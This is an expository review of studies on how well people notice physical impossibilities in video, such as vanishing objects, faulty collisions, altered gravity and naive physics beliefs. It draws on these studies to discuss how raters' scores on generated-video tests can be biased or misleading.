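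The signal dipped within 200 to 300 milliseconds of an object failing to appear (p = 0.03) or an extra one emerging (p = 0.05), and the dip was clearer over the next tenth of a second (p = 0.01 for both). A vanishing is subtle in these clips because the viewer sees only an empty patch of floor where an object should be. Some ordinary clips also showed hints of a dip, so the signal does not perfectly distinguish impossible events from ordinary ones. The dip persisted through hundreds of repetitions, unlike the response in the scanner.

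In a second experiment with 16 new people, the researchers added a black rectangle behind the screen and explained that it was a hole that objects could fall into or climb out of. The screen covered the hole at the critical moment, so people saw the same thing at that point as in the first experiment. The dip for vanishing objects no longer appeared. For extra objects a later dip remained (p = 0.049), perhaps because climbing out of a hole goes against gravity. At the end of the clip, people still held the fallen object in memory, whereas in the first experiment they had stopped holding the vanished one in memory.

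This suggests that the brain responds to the physical meaning of the event as well as to the image. The evidence that the two experiments differ is weaker than their separate results make it seem, because a direct comparison was only marginally significant (p = 0.076) and the groups were small.

### How often adults give the right answer

The best evidence on how many violations people would flag comes from two sets of computer-generated clips that copy the matched design of the infant studies, because brain recordings don't measure this.

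Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, made clips in groups of four. In the permanence clips, for example, a scene begins with one or two objects, a screen rises and falls, and the scene ends with one or two objects. The four combinations give two possible clips and two impossible ones. Every frame of an impossible clip also occurs in a possible clip, so a viewer cannot identify the impossible clips from traces of editing, such as a pasted shadow.

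The researchers recruited 540 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They showed each person eight possible clips, told them that some of the following clips would show impossible events, and then asked them to score 40 clips from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). In the impossible clips, an object could vanish or appear, change shape, or jump to another place, in plain view or behind a screen. The job took about seven minutes and paid one dollar.

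*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,416 longer and more realistic clips, in which a moving object or a camera turn hides part of the action. It adds violations of solidity, such as a ball rolling through a brick. Three annotators scored each clip from 1 to 4 after watching ten plausible examples, and the majority decided the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test, where guessing would give 50.

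| Violation | IntPhys, in view | IntPhys, hidden | IntPhys 2, fixed camera | IntPhys 2, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes or appears | 82 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Object changes shape (or texture, in IntPhys 2) | 78 | 70 | 97 | 90 |
| Object jumps to another place | 72 | 53 | 99 | 94 |
| Object passes through another | – | – | 96 | 95 |

On the older test, people did worst with hidden jumps, answering wrong slightly more often than right when the objects were moving. The paper's text describes the visible jumps as the ones near chance, but its figures show it was the hidden ones. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) also reports that "teleportation" behind a screen is harder to detect than the test's other violations, for software as well as for people. The number of objects made little difference, though no clip had more than three.

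If the published error rates are plain shares of wrong answers, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, because half of the clips are impossible. That gives 0.64 for objects that vanish or appear in plain view, 0.40 when this happens behind a screen, and 0.06 for hidden jumps, compared with 0.21 in the shadow experiment. So a violation of even one of the most basic rules can be harder to notice than a wrong shadow if the viewer has to work out what happened out of sight.

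Accuracy on the newer test was far higher, at 96 per cent on the main set. Scene complexity hardly affected accuracy, which was 96 per cent on the easy clips, 98 on the medium ones and 96 on the hard ones. On a separate set of hard clips with moving cameras, accuracy was 92 per cent. The AI models the researchers tested in 2025 scored little better than chance on the same clips.

Part of the gap between the two tests comes from voting. If three raters are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

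3p² − 2p³

If three annotators vote and their errors are independent, each needs to be right only about 89 per cent of the time for the majority to reach 96.4 per cent. If they tended to fail on the same clips, voting helped less and individual accuracy was nearer to 96 per cent. But voting cannot explain the whole gap between the two tests. Three people who are each right 70 per cent of the time, as on the older test's hidden vanishings, would reach 78 per cent by majority vote, well short of the 99 or 100 per cent on the newer test. On hidden jumps, a vote of three would raise accuracy only from 53 to about 54 per cent, because voting helps little when each rater is right barely more than half the time.

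The choice of clips probably matters too. Bordes and colleagues checked that their violations were clear and matched people's judgements, because they wanted a test people would find easy. They also say the artificial-looking screens in the older test lowered human scores. Nobody has selected video models' errors for clarity, so 96 per cent is closer to an upper limit for a panel of three than to a forecast for one rater.

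Neither test includes floating objects. The evidence that people notice when an object lacks support comes from infants' looking times and from the first group of 17 adults in the scanner. For that group, Liu and colleagues combined hovering objects with objects that pass through others. A floating cup may well be as easy to spot as a vanishing one, but these studies provide no hit rate for it.

### From surprise to a reported fault

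A brain response to an impossible event does not mean that the viewer will report it. Participants in the two brain studies did not have to say whether an event was possible. In the EEG experiments, people remembered the remaining object equally well (88 per cent correct) whether the other had vanished inexplicably or fallen down a hole. The disruption in the recordings was not reflected in their answers, though the memory task was not designed to detect it.

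The participants were also paying close attention. Two animations played at once, an arrow pointed to the one people should watch, and the memory task required them to follow the one or two objects in it. The researchers calculated their signal by subtracting activity on one side of the brain from activity on the other, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an object vanishes while no one is watching it. A generated street scene may contain dozens of moving things, and people can miss large changes in the ones they are not watching. Riochet and colleagues attribute their participants' errors to limited attention, even though the scenes had at most three objects.

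An explanation can also remove the surprise. Infants may look for explanations themselves, as *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) argues. Liu and colleagues describe evidence that infants explore a ball after it seems to roll through a wall, but stop if they see that the wall has an archway. This is sensible when the explanation is real, since a ball that rolls through an archway has not broken any physical law.

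A rater may explain away an impossible event by assuming something that the clip does not show. If a cup is missing when the camera pans back to a table, someone out of shot could have taken it. A rater who must flag only clear glitches, as in *Physion-Eval*, has a good reason to let the clip pass. People taking the IntPhys tests had less reason to look for such explanations, because the researchers had warned them that some clips would contain impossible events or errors.

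A rater who notices that something is wrong may not know which physical law the event broke. Balaban and colleagues cite a study in which adults watched a version of the drawbridge event, where a screen seemed to pass through a solid object. The researchers meant to show a violation of solidity, but most of the adults said that the object had disappeared, which would violate permanence. A minority said that the object must be elastic. A rater who believed this could reasonably approve the clip, because nothing impossible would have happened.

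The brain recordings are no more specific. The attention areas in the MRI study responded to both impossible motion and odd behaviour, and the researchers found no consistent pattern of activity that separated expected from unexpected events. Scores for individual laws, like those Lin and colleagues collected for *PhyGround*, may therefore be less reliable than a simple judgement that something is wrong. It is safer for raters to describe what they saw in ordinary words, such as "the box disappeared", and for an analyst who knows how the clip was made to identify the law that was broken.

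## How large an error in motion must be before people notice

Some violations of physical law are matters of degree, unlike an object vanishing. A ball may leave a collision at the wrong angle, a dropped cup may fall too slowly, or a wheel may spin too fast for the push it received. As with shadows, whether people notice depends on the size of the error.

Much of the evidence comes from computer animation, where programmers want to know how much accuracy they can give up. *Collisions and Perception* (O'Sullivan and Dingliana, 2001) cites a simulated avalanche that took an average of 97 seconds per frame to compute. A game has to draw dozens of frames every second, so its programmers must simplify the physics, preferably where players won't notice.

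### Finding the threshold with a staircase

The acceptance threshold is the size of distortion at which observers call an event natural half the time. Researchers can find it with the staircase method, which uses each answer to choose the next distortion. They could also show every size of distortion many times, but that would waste most of the trials on distortions far from the threshold.

Suppose one ball hits another and the second moves off after a delay. The program starts with no delay and lengthens it in large steps until the observer calls the event distorted. It then shortens the delay in smaller steps until the observer calls the event natural, lengthens it again, and so on. Each change of direction is a reversal. If the last four reversals come at 80, 40, 80 and 40 milliseconds, the threshold is their average, 60 milliseconds. The delay settles near the point where the observer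 gives each answer half the time, because most answers above that point shorten the delay and most answers below it lengthen the delay.

Another staircase starts with a large distortion and gradually reduces it. An observer who answers consistently should reach about the same threshold from both directions. The program also mixes trials from several staircases at random so that observers cannot guess what comes next.

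A threshold found this way depends both on how well observers see a distortion and on how readily they object to it. An instruction to flag only clear glitches, like the one in *Physion-Eval*, would therefore raise the threshold even if observers saw the distortions just as well. The threshold comes without a false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from it.

### Two balls in outer space

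In *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, Kaiser and Proffitt (1987) used staircase procedures to test how well people detect faulty collisions. A moving disc struck a stationary one, and they distorted the discs' directions, speeds or timing after the impact. They concluded that people judge such collisions competently, both with friction and without it, as in outer space, which almost nobody has experienced.

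Kaiser later joined a team that repeated the work with shaded, three-dimensional balls (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003, *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*). Observers watched a ball enter from the right and strike a stationary ball off-centre, then judged whether the event looked natural or distorted. The researchers told them to imagine the balls in outer space, with equal masses and no gravity or friction. Fifteen people took part in the first block of experiments and 14 in each of the other two.

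On average, observers accepted delays of 60 milliseconds between the impact and the response, or about one and a half frames of film at 24 frames per second. Fourteen of the 15 observers accepted longer delays when the striking ball moved more slowly. The researchers' own test found no significant effect of speed, but speed probably matters, because a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand times if it made no difference.

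Sometimes the stationary ball moved off before the other one reached it, leaving a gap between them. Kaiser and Proffitt's observers accepted no such gap, but those in the 2003 study accepted some, and far larger ones when the camera angle hid the gap (p < 0.0001). In the 2001 experiments, 20 people stared at a fixed point while balls bounced apart elsewhere on the screen, sometimes without touching. They missed more gaps when the collision was further from that point, especially when the gap was 4 millimetres instead of 8.

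Observers accepted errors of direction much more readily in the striking ball than in the struck one (p < 0.0001). O'Sullivan and colleagues assume this is because viewers watch the struck ball, but they did not test this. Observers also accepted too wide an angle between the departing balls more readily than too narrow an angle. Kaiser and Proffitt had found that people tolerated larger errors when the struck disc veered downwards, and suspected that viewers expected gravity to pull it. But in that study the moving disc always hit the other from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues also had the ball hit from below, people tolerated larger errors upwards, so they were accepting a wider angle rather than expecting gravity to pull the ball down.

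Observers tolerated gains in speed more than losses, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05). This is a bad bias for someone checking generated video, because friction can explain a loss of speed in an everyday scene, but a gain needs a source of energy, and often none is visible. But the bias doesn't apply to all motion. When Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to animated human jumps in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, people noticed extra acceleration more easily than extra deceleration.

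Thresholds also vary between displays. Observers in the 2003 study accepted errors of direction almost twice as large as observers in the 1987 study did, although the collisions were very similar. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the three-dimensional balls in the 2003 study made people less certain. The balls and screen were also larger than in 1987. A threshold in degrees or milliseconds measured on one display is therefore a poor guide to what people will accept on another.

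### From a threshold to a probability

A threshold gives the error that people accept half the time. To estimate how often they would accept other errors, O'Sullivan and colleagues used a bell-shaped curve:

p(x) = e^(−x²/(2δ²)), with δ = T/√(ln 4)

Here x is the size of the error, T is the threshold and p is the probability that an observer accepts the event. Putting the value of δ into the first formula gives a simpler version:

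p(x) = 2^(−(x/T)²)

At twice the threshold, the probability that observers would accept the event is 2⁻⁴, or one in 16. With a threshold of 60 milliseconds, they would accept a delay of 30 milliseconds 84 per cent of the time, 90 milliseconds 21 per cent, and 120 milliseconds 6 per cent. People tolerate some errors more in one direction than in the other, so the researchers used a separate threshold for each direction.

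Only the halfway point of this curve comes from the experiment; the rest is assumed. The formula also implies that people accept every undistorted event, but people in the shadow experiment wrongly flagged a quarter of the correct scenes. Finally, it assumes that all observers have the same threshold. If half had a threshold of 40 milliseconds and half 80, the average threshold would still be 60, but the group would accept a delay of 120 milliseconds about 11 per cent of the time instead of 6.

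The researchers applied the curve to two animations in which a program steered bouncing balls towards a target. The average probability that viewers would accept the direction of a bounce was 0.89 in the first animation and 0.88 in the second. But the least plausible bounce had a probability of only 0.02 in the first and 0.35 in the second. An animation can therefore have a high average even if it contains a bounce that almost nobody would accept.

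It is harder to predict which errors people will notice in crowded scenes. In *Fool Me Twice*, Yeh, Reinman and colleagues (2009) simulated cannonballs and cars smashing into a brick building with ten people inside. They found that thresholds from two-ball collisions were no use for judging such a scene, where errors are hard to detect and may cancel out. They also simulated a simpler scene, with four balls and a chain of squares, twice from the same starting point. The two runs ended in visibly different arrangements, yet both looked physically correct, which supports Lin and colleagues' objection to judging clips against a single recording.

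### Bounces and gravity

Twardy and Bingham (2002) asked 12 people to rate a simulated bouncing ball from 1 (unnatural) to 5 (natural). In some clips they changed how much speed the ball kept at each bounce. In others, they gradually made gravity stronger or weaker while the ball was moving. People watched each clip three times before rating it. The table below uses their counts for the longest clips, which lasted 4.5 seconds.

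| What the clip showed | Possible? | Rated 1 or 2 (%) | Rated 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball keeps 60% of its speed at each bounce | Yes | 41 | 53 |
| Ball keeps 90% | Yes | 14 | 64 |
| Ball keeps 100% | No | 42 | 25 |
| Ball leaves with 110% | No | 92 | 3 |
| Ball leaves with 120% | No | 97 | 3 |
| Gravity falls to 10% of normal | No | 91 | 6 |
| Gravity falls to 55% | No | 37 | 32 |
| Gravity stays normal | Yes | 13 | 65 |
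| Gravity rises to 190% | No | 3 | 75 |
| Gravity rises to 280% | No | 11 | 75 |

If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, people were very good at telling the ball that gained 10 per cent in speed from the one that lost 10 per cent (J = 0.78). They were equally good at telling the largest fall in gravity from normal gravity (J = 0.79). But when gravity nearly tripled, they rated the motion at least as natural as under normal gravity (J of about zero). They also rejected a dull but possible ball about as often as one that lost no speed, which no real ball can do.

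Longer clips made the errors easier to see. When gravity weakened fastest, people gave a low rating in 91 per cent of cases if the clip lasted 4.5 seconds, but in only 52 per cent when shorter clips are included. One reason is that gravity had less time to change in the shorter clips, falling only to half its normal strength in 2.5 seconds.

Twardy and Bingham suggest that everyday experience explains why observers responded differently to stronger and weaker gravity. A bouncing ball can hardly rise higher than its speed allows, but it often rises less because of friction. Increasing gravity keeps each bounce low and makes the bounces come faster, as they do with an ordinary ball. Decreasing gravity keeps the ball in the air longer and slows the rhythm, and many observers described this motion as "floaty". People can judge a regular rhythm quite precisely. In an experiment by Pittenger (1990)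 that Twardy and Bingham describe, observers noticed when the timing of a pendulum's swing was off by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

People accept larger errors in the motion of thrown balls. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that observers had a "remarkable tolerance" for impossible flight paths, and linked this tolerance to false beliefs about throwing.

### Noticing a difference without objecting to it

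People might accept increasing gravity because they cannot see the difference, or because they see it and think it looks fine. Twardy and Bingham tested this by showing five people pairs of clips and asking whether both showed the same kind of motion. All five could distinguish increasing gravity from normal gravity, with d′ between about 1.0 and 2.2. When asked which clip looked more natural, four did no better than guessing, and the fifth chose increasing gravity almost every time. In a final experiment with clearer instructions, two people told the clips apart very reliably, though they found it hard, and both thought increasing gravity looked more natural.

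These groups were tiny, but *Perceptual plausibility of exaggerated realistic motion* (Schmidt, Noejovich and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with many more people. The researchers studied "squash and stretch", in which animators lengthen a ball as it falls and flatten it when it lands. A real ball does flatten a little on impact, but air cannot stretch a falling ball the way cartoons show. The researchers kept the bounce height physically correct and exaggerated only the change in shape, by up to 100 per cent, at which point the ball was twice as long in one direction as in the other.

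In the first experiment, 36 people could detect an exaggeration of about 10 per cent on average. Another 72 people then rated how plausible the motion was. They found slightly exaggerated bounces as plausible as accurate ones, and half of them still found an exaggeration of 30 per cent plausible. So the error had to be about three times the detectable size before half of the observers rejected the motion as implausible.

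People were somewhat stricter when the ball was labelled as a bowling ball or a tennis ball, or when it was shown in realistic detail, but they still accepted impossible changes in shape. Most participants were students in their early twenties who had seen plenty of cartoons. The researchers doubt that familiarity with cartoons fully explains the results, because they had asked participants to compare the ball with a real event and because people see even more live-action film.

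Some raters see the difference but prefer the impossible version, so a study that tests whether people can see a difference may greatly overestimate how often raters will report an error. Replaying the clip or enlarging the screen could help raters who cannot see the difference, but not those who prefer the impossible version.

### Why spin is harder to judge

In *Understanding natural dynamics*, Proffitt and Gilden (1989) divide motion into two classes. A freely falling ball belongs to the first, because its path depends only on the movement of its centre of mass and an observer can treat it as a single point. A top spinning on a table belongs to the second, because its shape, tilt and distribution of mass all matter. They argue that people can use only one kind of information at a time, which is often enough for a falling ball but not for a spinning top.

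A spinning satellite gives a clear example. When it opens its solar panels, more of its mass moves away from the centre and its spin slows down, like that of a skater who extends both arms. The product of the moment of inertia I, which measures how far the mass lies from the axis, and the rate of spin ω stays the same:

I₁ω₁ = I₂ω₂

If opening its panels doubles a spinning satellite's moment of inertia, the satellite must spin half as fast. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, describe an experiment in which people watched animations of such a satellite and judged whether its new rate of spin was natural. They rejected a satellite that stopped completely or reversed its spin. They accepted all the other outcomes equally, including one in which the satellite sped up as the panels opened.

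People miss errors in spin because they do not know how fast an object should turn, although they can see how fast it is turning. Kaiser found in 1990 that people distinguish rates of rotation almost as well as speeds in a straight line. Proffitt and Kaiser suggest that the visual system uses rotation mainly to work out an object's shape, and uses the path of its centre to work out where it is going. In related tests on wheels and gyroscopes, 20 high-school physics teachers had no better intuitions than students, although the teachers could solve the problems on paper.

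O'Sullivan and colleagues found the same difficulty in collisions. In the third part of their experiment, a ball struck a block or an L-shaped, T-shaped or plus-shaped object and set it spinning. Observers accepted larger errors in spin than in straight-line speed, and they strongly preferred too much spin to too little (p < 0.0001). They complained about this task more than any other. Earlier results from the same laboratory suggest that adding a random spin can hide errors in a collision, and sometimes looks more plausible than the correct motion.

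### When leniency is correct

Some of the observers' tolerance for wrong spin was reasonable, because a spin that was wrong for an object of the same material as the ball would have been right for a lighter or heavier material. The researchers told observers to assume that the densities were equal, but nothing on the screen showed it. This reasoning does not apply to the collisions between two balls, because no combination of masses could have produced the distorted motion.

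Errors in speed are even harder to notice in liquids. In *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019) asked ten people to adjust the speed of 22 films of real events, each about a second long, to find the fastest and slowest versions that still looked natural. For most films, people accepted speeds from about half to twice the original. The range was much narrower for films of moving people or falling objects (p < 0.001), but it was wide for fountains, even though falling water obeys gravity too. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that slow water may look like a thicker liquid, and that a tree swaying too fast may look as if it is in a stronger wind.

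Unknown size can excuse a wrong speed as well. An object that falls from rest covers a height h in time t:

h = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds. At half speed the same film shows a fall of 0.90 seconds, which is correct for a height of four metres. Someone who cannot tell whether the scene shows a model cliff or a real one has no way of knowing that the fall is too slow. Film-makers exploit this when they slow down footage of miniature sets to make them look large.

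Kobayashi and Motoyoshi's observers were stricter about films of people, perhaps partly because a person in the shot gives viewers a sense of scale. The researchers themselves point to the brain's specialised processing of body movement. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) also found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors in jumps when the character looked more human.

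Anyone who builds test clips for raters needs to rule out physically possible explanations for motion that looks wrong. Twardy and Bingham did this by telling people the ball's size, weight and distance, and a familiar object in the shot can serve the same purpose. Without such information, a slow fall or an odd spin may be possible, and a rater who reasonably accepts it will be scored as having missed an error.

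## When raters hold wrong beliefs about physics

Raters can misjudge a clip that shows everything they need because they hold a false belief about how objects move. Psychologists call this a naive physics error. It differs from a reasonable guess about something the clip leaves unclear, such as accepting a slow fall because the cliff might be taller than it looks. Unlike random errors, naive physics errors bias many people's judgments in the same direction.

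### Three mistaken beliefs

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. In the best-known problem, a ball rolls through a curved tube lying flat on a table, and the student draws its path after it leaves. Many students drew a path that kept curving. McCloskey and colleagues found that over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, had striking misconceptions about motion. Across this study and several later ones, about 36 per cent of the predicted paths were curved, compared with 49 per cent among people with no physics education.

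The correct path is straight. Inside the tube, the wall pushes the ball towards the centre of the curve, which makes it turn. Once the ball leaves the tube, no sideways force acts on it, so it keeps the direction it had at the exit.

Many people also wrongly believe that an object dropped by a moving person falls straight down. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023), a review of the field, describes work on this "straight-down belief", which McCloskey, Washburn and Felch studied in 1983. In a pencil-and-paper task, about half of the participants predicted that a ball released by a moving carrier would fall vertically. When participants then walked along a straight path and tried to drop a ball on a target, about half released it directly above the target and missed.

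They missed because the ball keeps the walker's forward speed v as it falls. From a height h, it lands beyond the point of release by a distance of

d = v√(2h/g)

A ball dropped from a height of one metre by someone walking at 1.4 metres per second travels 63 centimetres forward before it lands. The walker moves forward by the same amount, so the ball seems to drop straight down beside the walker's hand. This may be why some people believe that it falls straight down.

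The third belief is that heavy objects fall much faster than light ones. Gravity pulls twice as hard on an object with twice the mass, but the object also needs twice the force to gain speed at the same rate. The two effects cancel (a = mg/m = g), so only air resistance makes a difference. *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini, 2019) gives the example of two identical plastic bottles, one full of water and one empty, dropped together from a height of one metre. Most people expect the full bottle to land well before the empty one, but they land almost together. The difference is modest even from great heights. In the seventeenth century, Giovanni Battista Riccioli dropped two clay balls of the same size from about 85 metres, a fall of just over four seconds. The heavier ball weighed twice as much and landed 0.83 seconds earlier. If speed were proportional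 to weight, the lighter ball would have taken twice as long.

### Recognising a motion that one cannot predict

Raters watch a clip of an event rather than predict it. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, tested whether seeing motion helps people judge it correctly. They asked people to pick the correct path for a ball leaving a curved tube, either from still pictures or from moving displays. Adults chose correctly more often when they saw the motion. Men did better than women in both conditions, and physics education did not explain the gap. With the moving displays, no man preferred an impetus path (one that keeps curving for a while), but some women still chose a curved path.

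Other wrong beliefs also affect people's judgments less when they see the event. Vicovaro describes people who thought objects fall at a constant speed but judged an accelerating fall more natural on video. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* cites research in which adults judged the motion of an object dropped from a moving carrier natural only if it followed a parabola.

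That result seems to conflict with another finding from the work on the straight-down belief. When participants watched videos and animations of such a drop, about half reported that the object had fallen vertically. Both findings can be true if people can sense that a motion looks right without being able to say what path the object took. In that case, a rater could correctly approve a clip but misdescribe the motion in it.

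Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues concluded in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* (1992) that animation helps people judge motion when only one property of the object affects how it moves. It stops helping when several properties matter, or when the display removes or degrades information about movement. If a clip is blurred, or something hides the ball at the crucial moment, a rater may therefore go back to predicting the motion instead of judging what they see.

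People can predict an object's path wrongly even after watching it move. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul asked 67 students to draw the path a pendulum's ball would take if someone cut the cord. About half watched the pendulum swing first, and the others saw only a still picture. Those who watched it swing drew the correct path no more often. When the cord was cut at the top of the swing, 6 per cent of them were correct, compared with 24 per cent of the others. The ball stops for an instant there, so it drops straight down, but many of those who had watched it swing thought it would keep moving sideways.

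### Where watching does not help

Wheels are hard to judge even in motion. Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, found that undergraduates made large errors both when they solved problems about wheels and when they watched wheels move. As with a spinning top, the distribution of mass matters. A wheel of mass m and radius r rolls down a slope of angle θ with an acceleration of

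a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mr²)

where I is its moment of inertia. For a thin hoop, I is mr² and the acceleration is ½ g sin θ. For a solid disc, I is half as large and the acceleration is ⅔ g sin θ. The hoop therefore takes about 15 per cent longer to reach the bottom, even if the two have the same size and weight. In other tests, people noticed when a wheel failed to speed up on a slope but could not tell one rate of acceleration from another.

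The 1992 rule about single properties doesn't cover every failure. Vicovaro describes experiments by Rohrer with a ball on a curved ramp. If friction is negligible, the ball's speed at any point depends only on how far it has descended. People believed that it depends on how steep the ramp is at that point, and most of them found animations that followed this belief more natural than correct ones.

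The belief about weight also persists when the animation is realistic. Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini let 30 students handle two balls of the same size, one of wood (55 grams) and one of polystyrene (5 grams). They then projected life-size animations of the falling balls on a wall, and the students rated each fall from 0 (completely unnatural) to 100 (completely natural). With air resistance, the real wooden ball would take about 0.67 seconds to reach the floor from the starting height of 2.2 metres, and the polystyrene ball about 0.72 seconds.

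The students accepted a large difference in how fast wooden and polystyrene balls fall. They rated a wooden ball falling under 2.1 times normal gravity about as natural as one falling at 0.9 times, which is close to correct. They also rated a polystyrene ball at half of normal gravity as no less natural than one at 0.9 times. But they gave low ratings to slow wooden balls and fast polystyrene ones. Twardy and Bingham had found that people tolerate extra gravity acting on a plain ball, and these results suggest that the tolerance depends on what the ball seems to be made of.

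Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion*, used similar spheres to test whether responses like the students' simply allow for air resistance. In one experiment, people adjusted the fall until it looked natural. The ball's apparent weight strongly affected people's responses, which did not properly account for air resistance.

Results for thrown balls are mixed. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, asked 176 students what happens to a ball's speed between the thrower and the catcher, and 47.2 per cent said it speeds up after leaving the hand. Nothing pushes the ball forward once the hand lets go, and it slows down as it rises. Eleven other people then rated animated throws between two stick figures. They found a throw that sped up in flight more natural than one with a constant horizontal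 speed when the ball left at a shallow angle of 10 degrees, but they preferred the constant speed at 45 degrees.

Hecht and Bertamini reduced gravity in the shallow throws to between 1.4 and 5.6 metres per second squared to keep every path the same size on the screen, so even the "correct" throw fell too slowly for Earth. In a later experiment with normal gravity, a three-dimensional thrower and an angle of 22.5 degrees, nine people rated the correct throw highest on average, though two of them gave their highest ratings to a ball that sped up after release.

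### What training changes

Physics training and practical experience do little to improve perceptual judgement. Proffitt and colleagues found that bicycle racers misunderstood wheels much as undergraduates and physics teachers did. Hecht and Bertamini repeated their questionnaire with 48 students, 36 of them on a sports studies course, and 39.6 per cent said that a thrown ball speeds up after release. Those who regularly played ball sports did no better, though the group was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

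Training helps with some problems on paper. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which physics instruction reduced errors in drawings of a pendulum's ball after the cord is cut. In another experiment, people with training were more likely to answer correctly about a ball leaving a curved tube, but not about more familiar problems, such as water leaving a curved hose. People did better on the hose problem than on the tube problem, although the physics is the same.

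Physics graduates hired to rate video may therefore miss the same violations as other raters. Training raters on video clips with feedback might work better than a physics course, but none of these studies tested it. The teachers' results also suggest that whoever writes the answer key is safer calculating a rolling wheel's correct motion than trusting an expert's impression of it.

### Noisy simulation or faulty rules

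Psychologists disagree about why the same person can be good at some physical judgements and bad at others. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that the mind works somewhat like the physics engine in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person starts with a slightly inaccurate impression of where the blocks are and simulates what happens next under roughly correct physical laws. Different inaccuracies give different outcomes. If the tower falls in seven out of ten simulations, the person is about 70 per cent confident it will fall. On this theory, errors come from noisy perception and mental shortcuts, not from simulating the wrong laws. Vicovaro reports that such models have matched people's judgements of towers, collisions, liquids and flying objects.

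Smith and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for simulation. In their first experiment, students placed a bucket to catch a pendulum's ball after the cord was cut, or chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. They could not see the ball fall. A model that combined the correct physical laws with noisy perception best fit the responses of 24 of the 32 students (75 per cent). It also predicted the direction of their average errors. When the same students drew the ball's path, only seven (22 per cent) drew it roughly correctly.

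But the model estimated the strength of gravity from people's answers instead of requiring them to know it, so "correct laws" here means the right kind of path, not the right rate of fall. The researchers had also set the pendulum's apparent distance so that its rhythm matched what people expect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a rater would notice an object falling at the wrong speed.

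The rival explanation is that people apply rules of thumb outside the situations where they work. Vicovaro traces many of these rules to handling objects. A heavy ball presses harder on the hand, so people expect it to fall faster. Hecht and Bertamini explain the thrown ball similarly, saying that people extend the thrower's effort to the ball after it has left the hand. Some errors also appear to be learned. In Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, preschool children did as well as college students on the curved tube, while school-age children did worse. Vicovaro reports the suggestion that older children have learned that objects tend to keep moving as they were, and wrongly apply this to a curve.

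Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2021) tested the simulation theory in experiments that Vicovaro describes. They showed people two balls rolling down ramps and over obstacles, stopped the video after two seconds and asked which ball would land first. People did worse than chance. Noise could at worst reduce a correct simulation to guessing, but it would not normally make people choose the wrong ball more often than the right one. When predicting the collapse of a block tower, people were also poor at noticing changes to the number and shape of the blocks, which is odd if they were simulating every block.

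Supporters of simulation can reply that the mind saves effort by simulating only the most important objects, as video games do. This could produce systematic errors as well as random ones. Vicovaro objects that nobody has explained how the mind chooses which objects to simulate, and that people accept large errors even in the motion of an object they are watching, such as a thrown ball.

Smith and colleagues think that people have one system for simulating motion and another for applying rules, and that the task determines which one they use. Placing a bucket requires a precise answer, so people simulate, while a drawing or a verbal explanation can rely on rules. They expect judgements of naturalness to draw on simulation, because the viewer has to follow the object's position over time. Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini instead suspect that asking whether a fall looks natural may make people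 think about what "natural" means and apply the rule that heavy things fall fast.

Their second experiment gives this some support. The same 30 students saw the balls start to fall and then disappear, and pressed a key when they thought the ball had reached the floor. They pressed only 29 milliseconds earlier for wood than for polystyrene. Air resistance would produce a gap of about 43 milliseconds over the whole fall, so the exaggerated belief about weight had almost gone. They still pressed too late in every condition, by nearly half a second on average when most of an accelerating fall was hidden.

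### How a false belief reverses the scores

One wrong belief can cause both false alarms and misses. A ball rolling down a smooth ramp that starts steep and then becomes gentler keeps gaining speed all the way down. A rater who thinks that speed depends on steepness may flag a real film of this because the ball seems too fast for the gentle slope. The same rater may approve a generated video in which the ball slows down where the slope eases.

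Suppose that a share b of raters always follow the false belief and the others are always right. On clips of this kind, the hit rate is 1 − b and the false alarm rate is b, so

J = (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b

If half of the raters hold the belief, J is zero. If 60 per cent hold it, J is −0.2, and a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Real raters are less consistent than this, but a clearly negative J for one type of event still probably means that they share a false belief about it. Inattention and a reluctance to flag can both bring J close to zero, but neither should push it reliably below zero.

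An overall average can hide worse-than-chance performance on one type of event. If 80 per cent of a test shows vanishing objects, with a J of 0.9, and 20 per cent shows balls on ramps, with a J of −0.4, the combined J is still 0.64. Reporting scores separately for each type of event avoids this problem.

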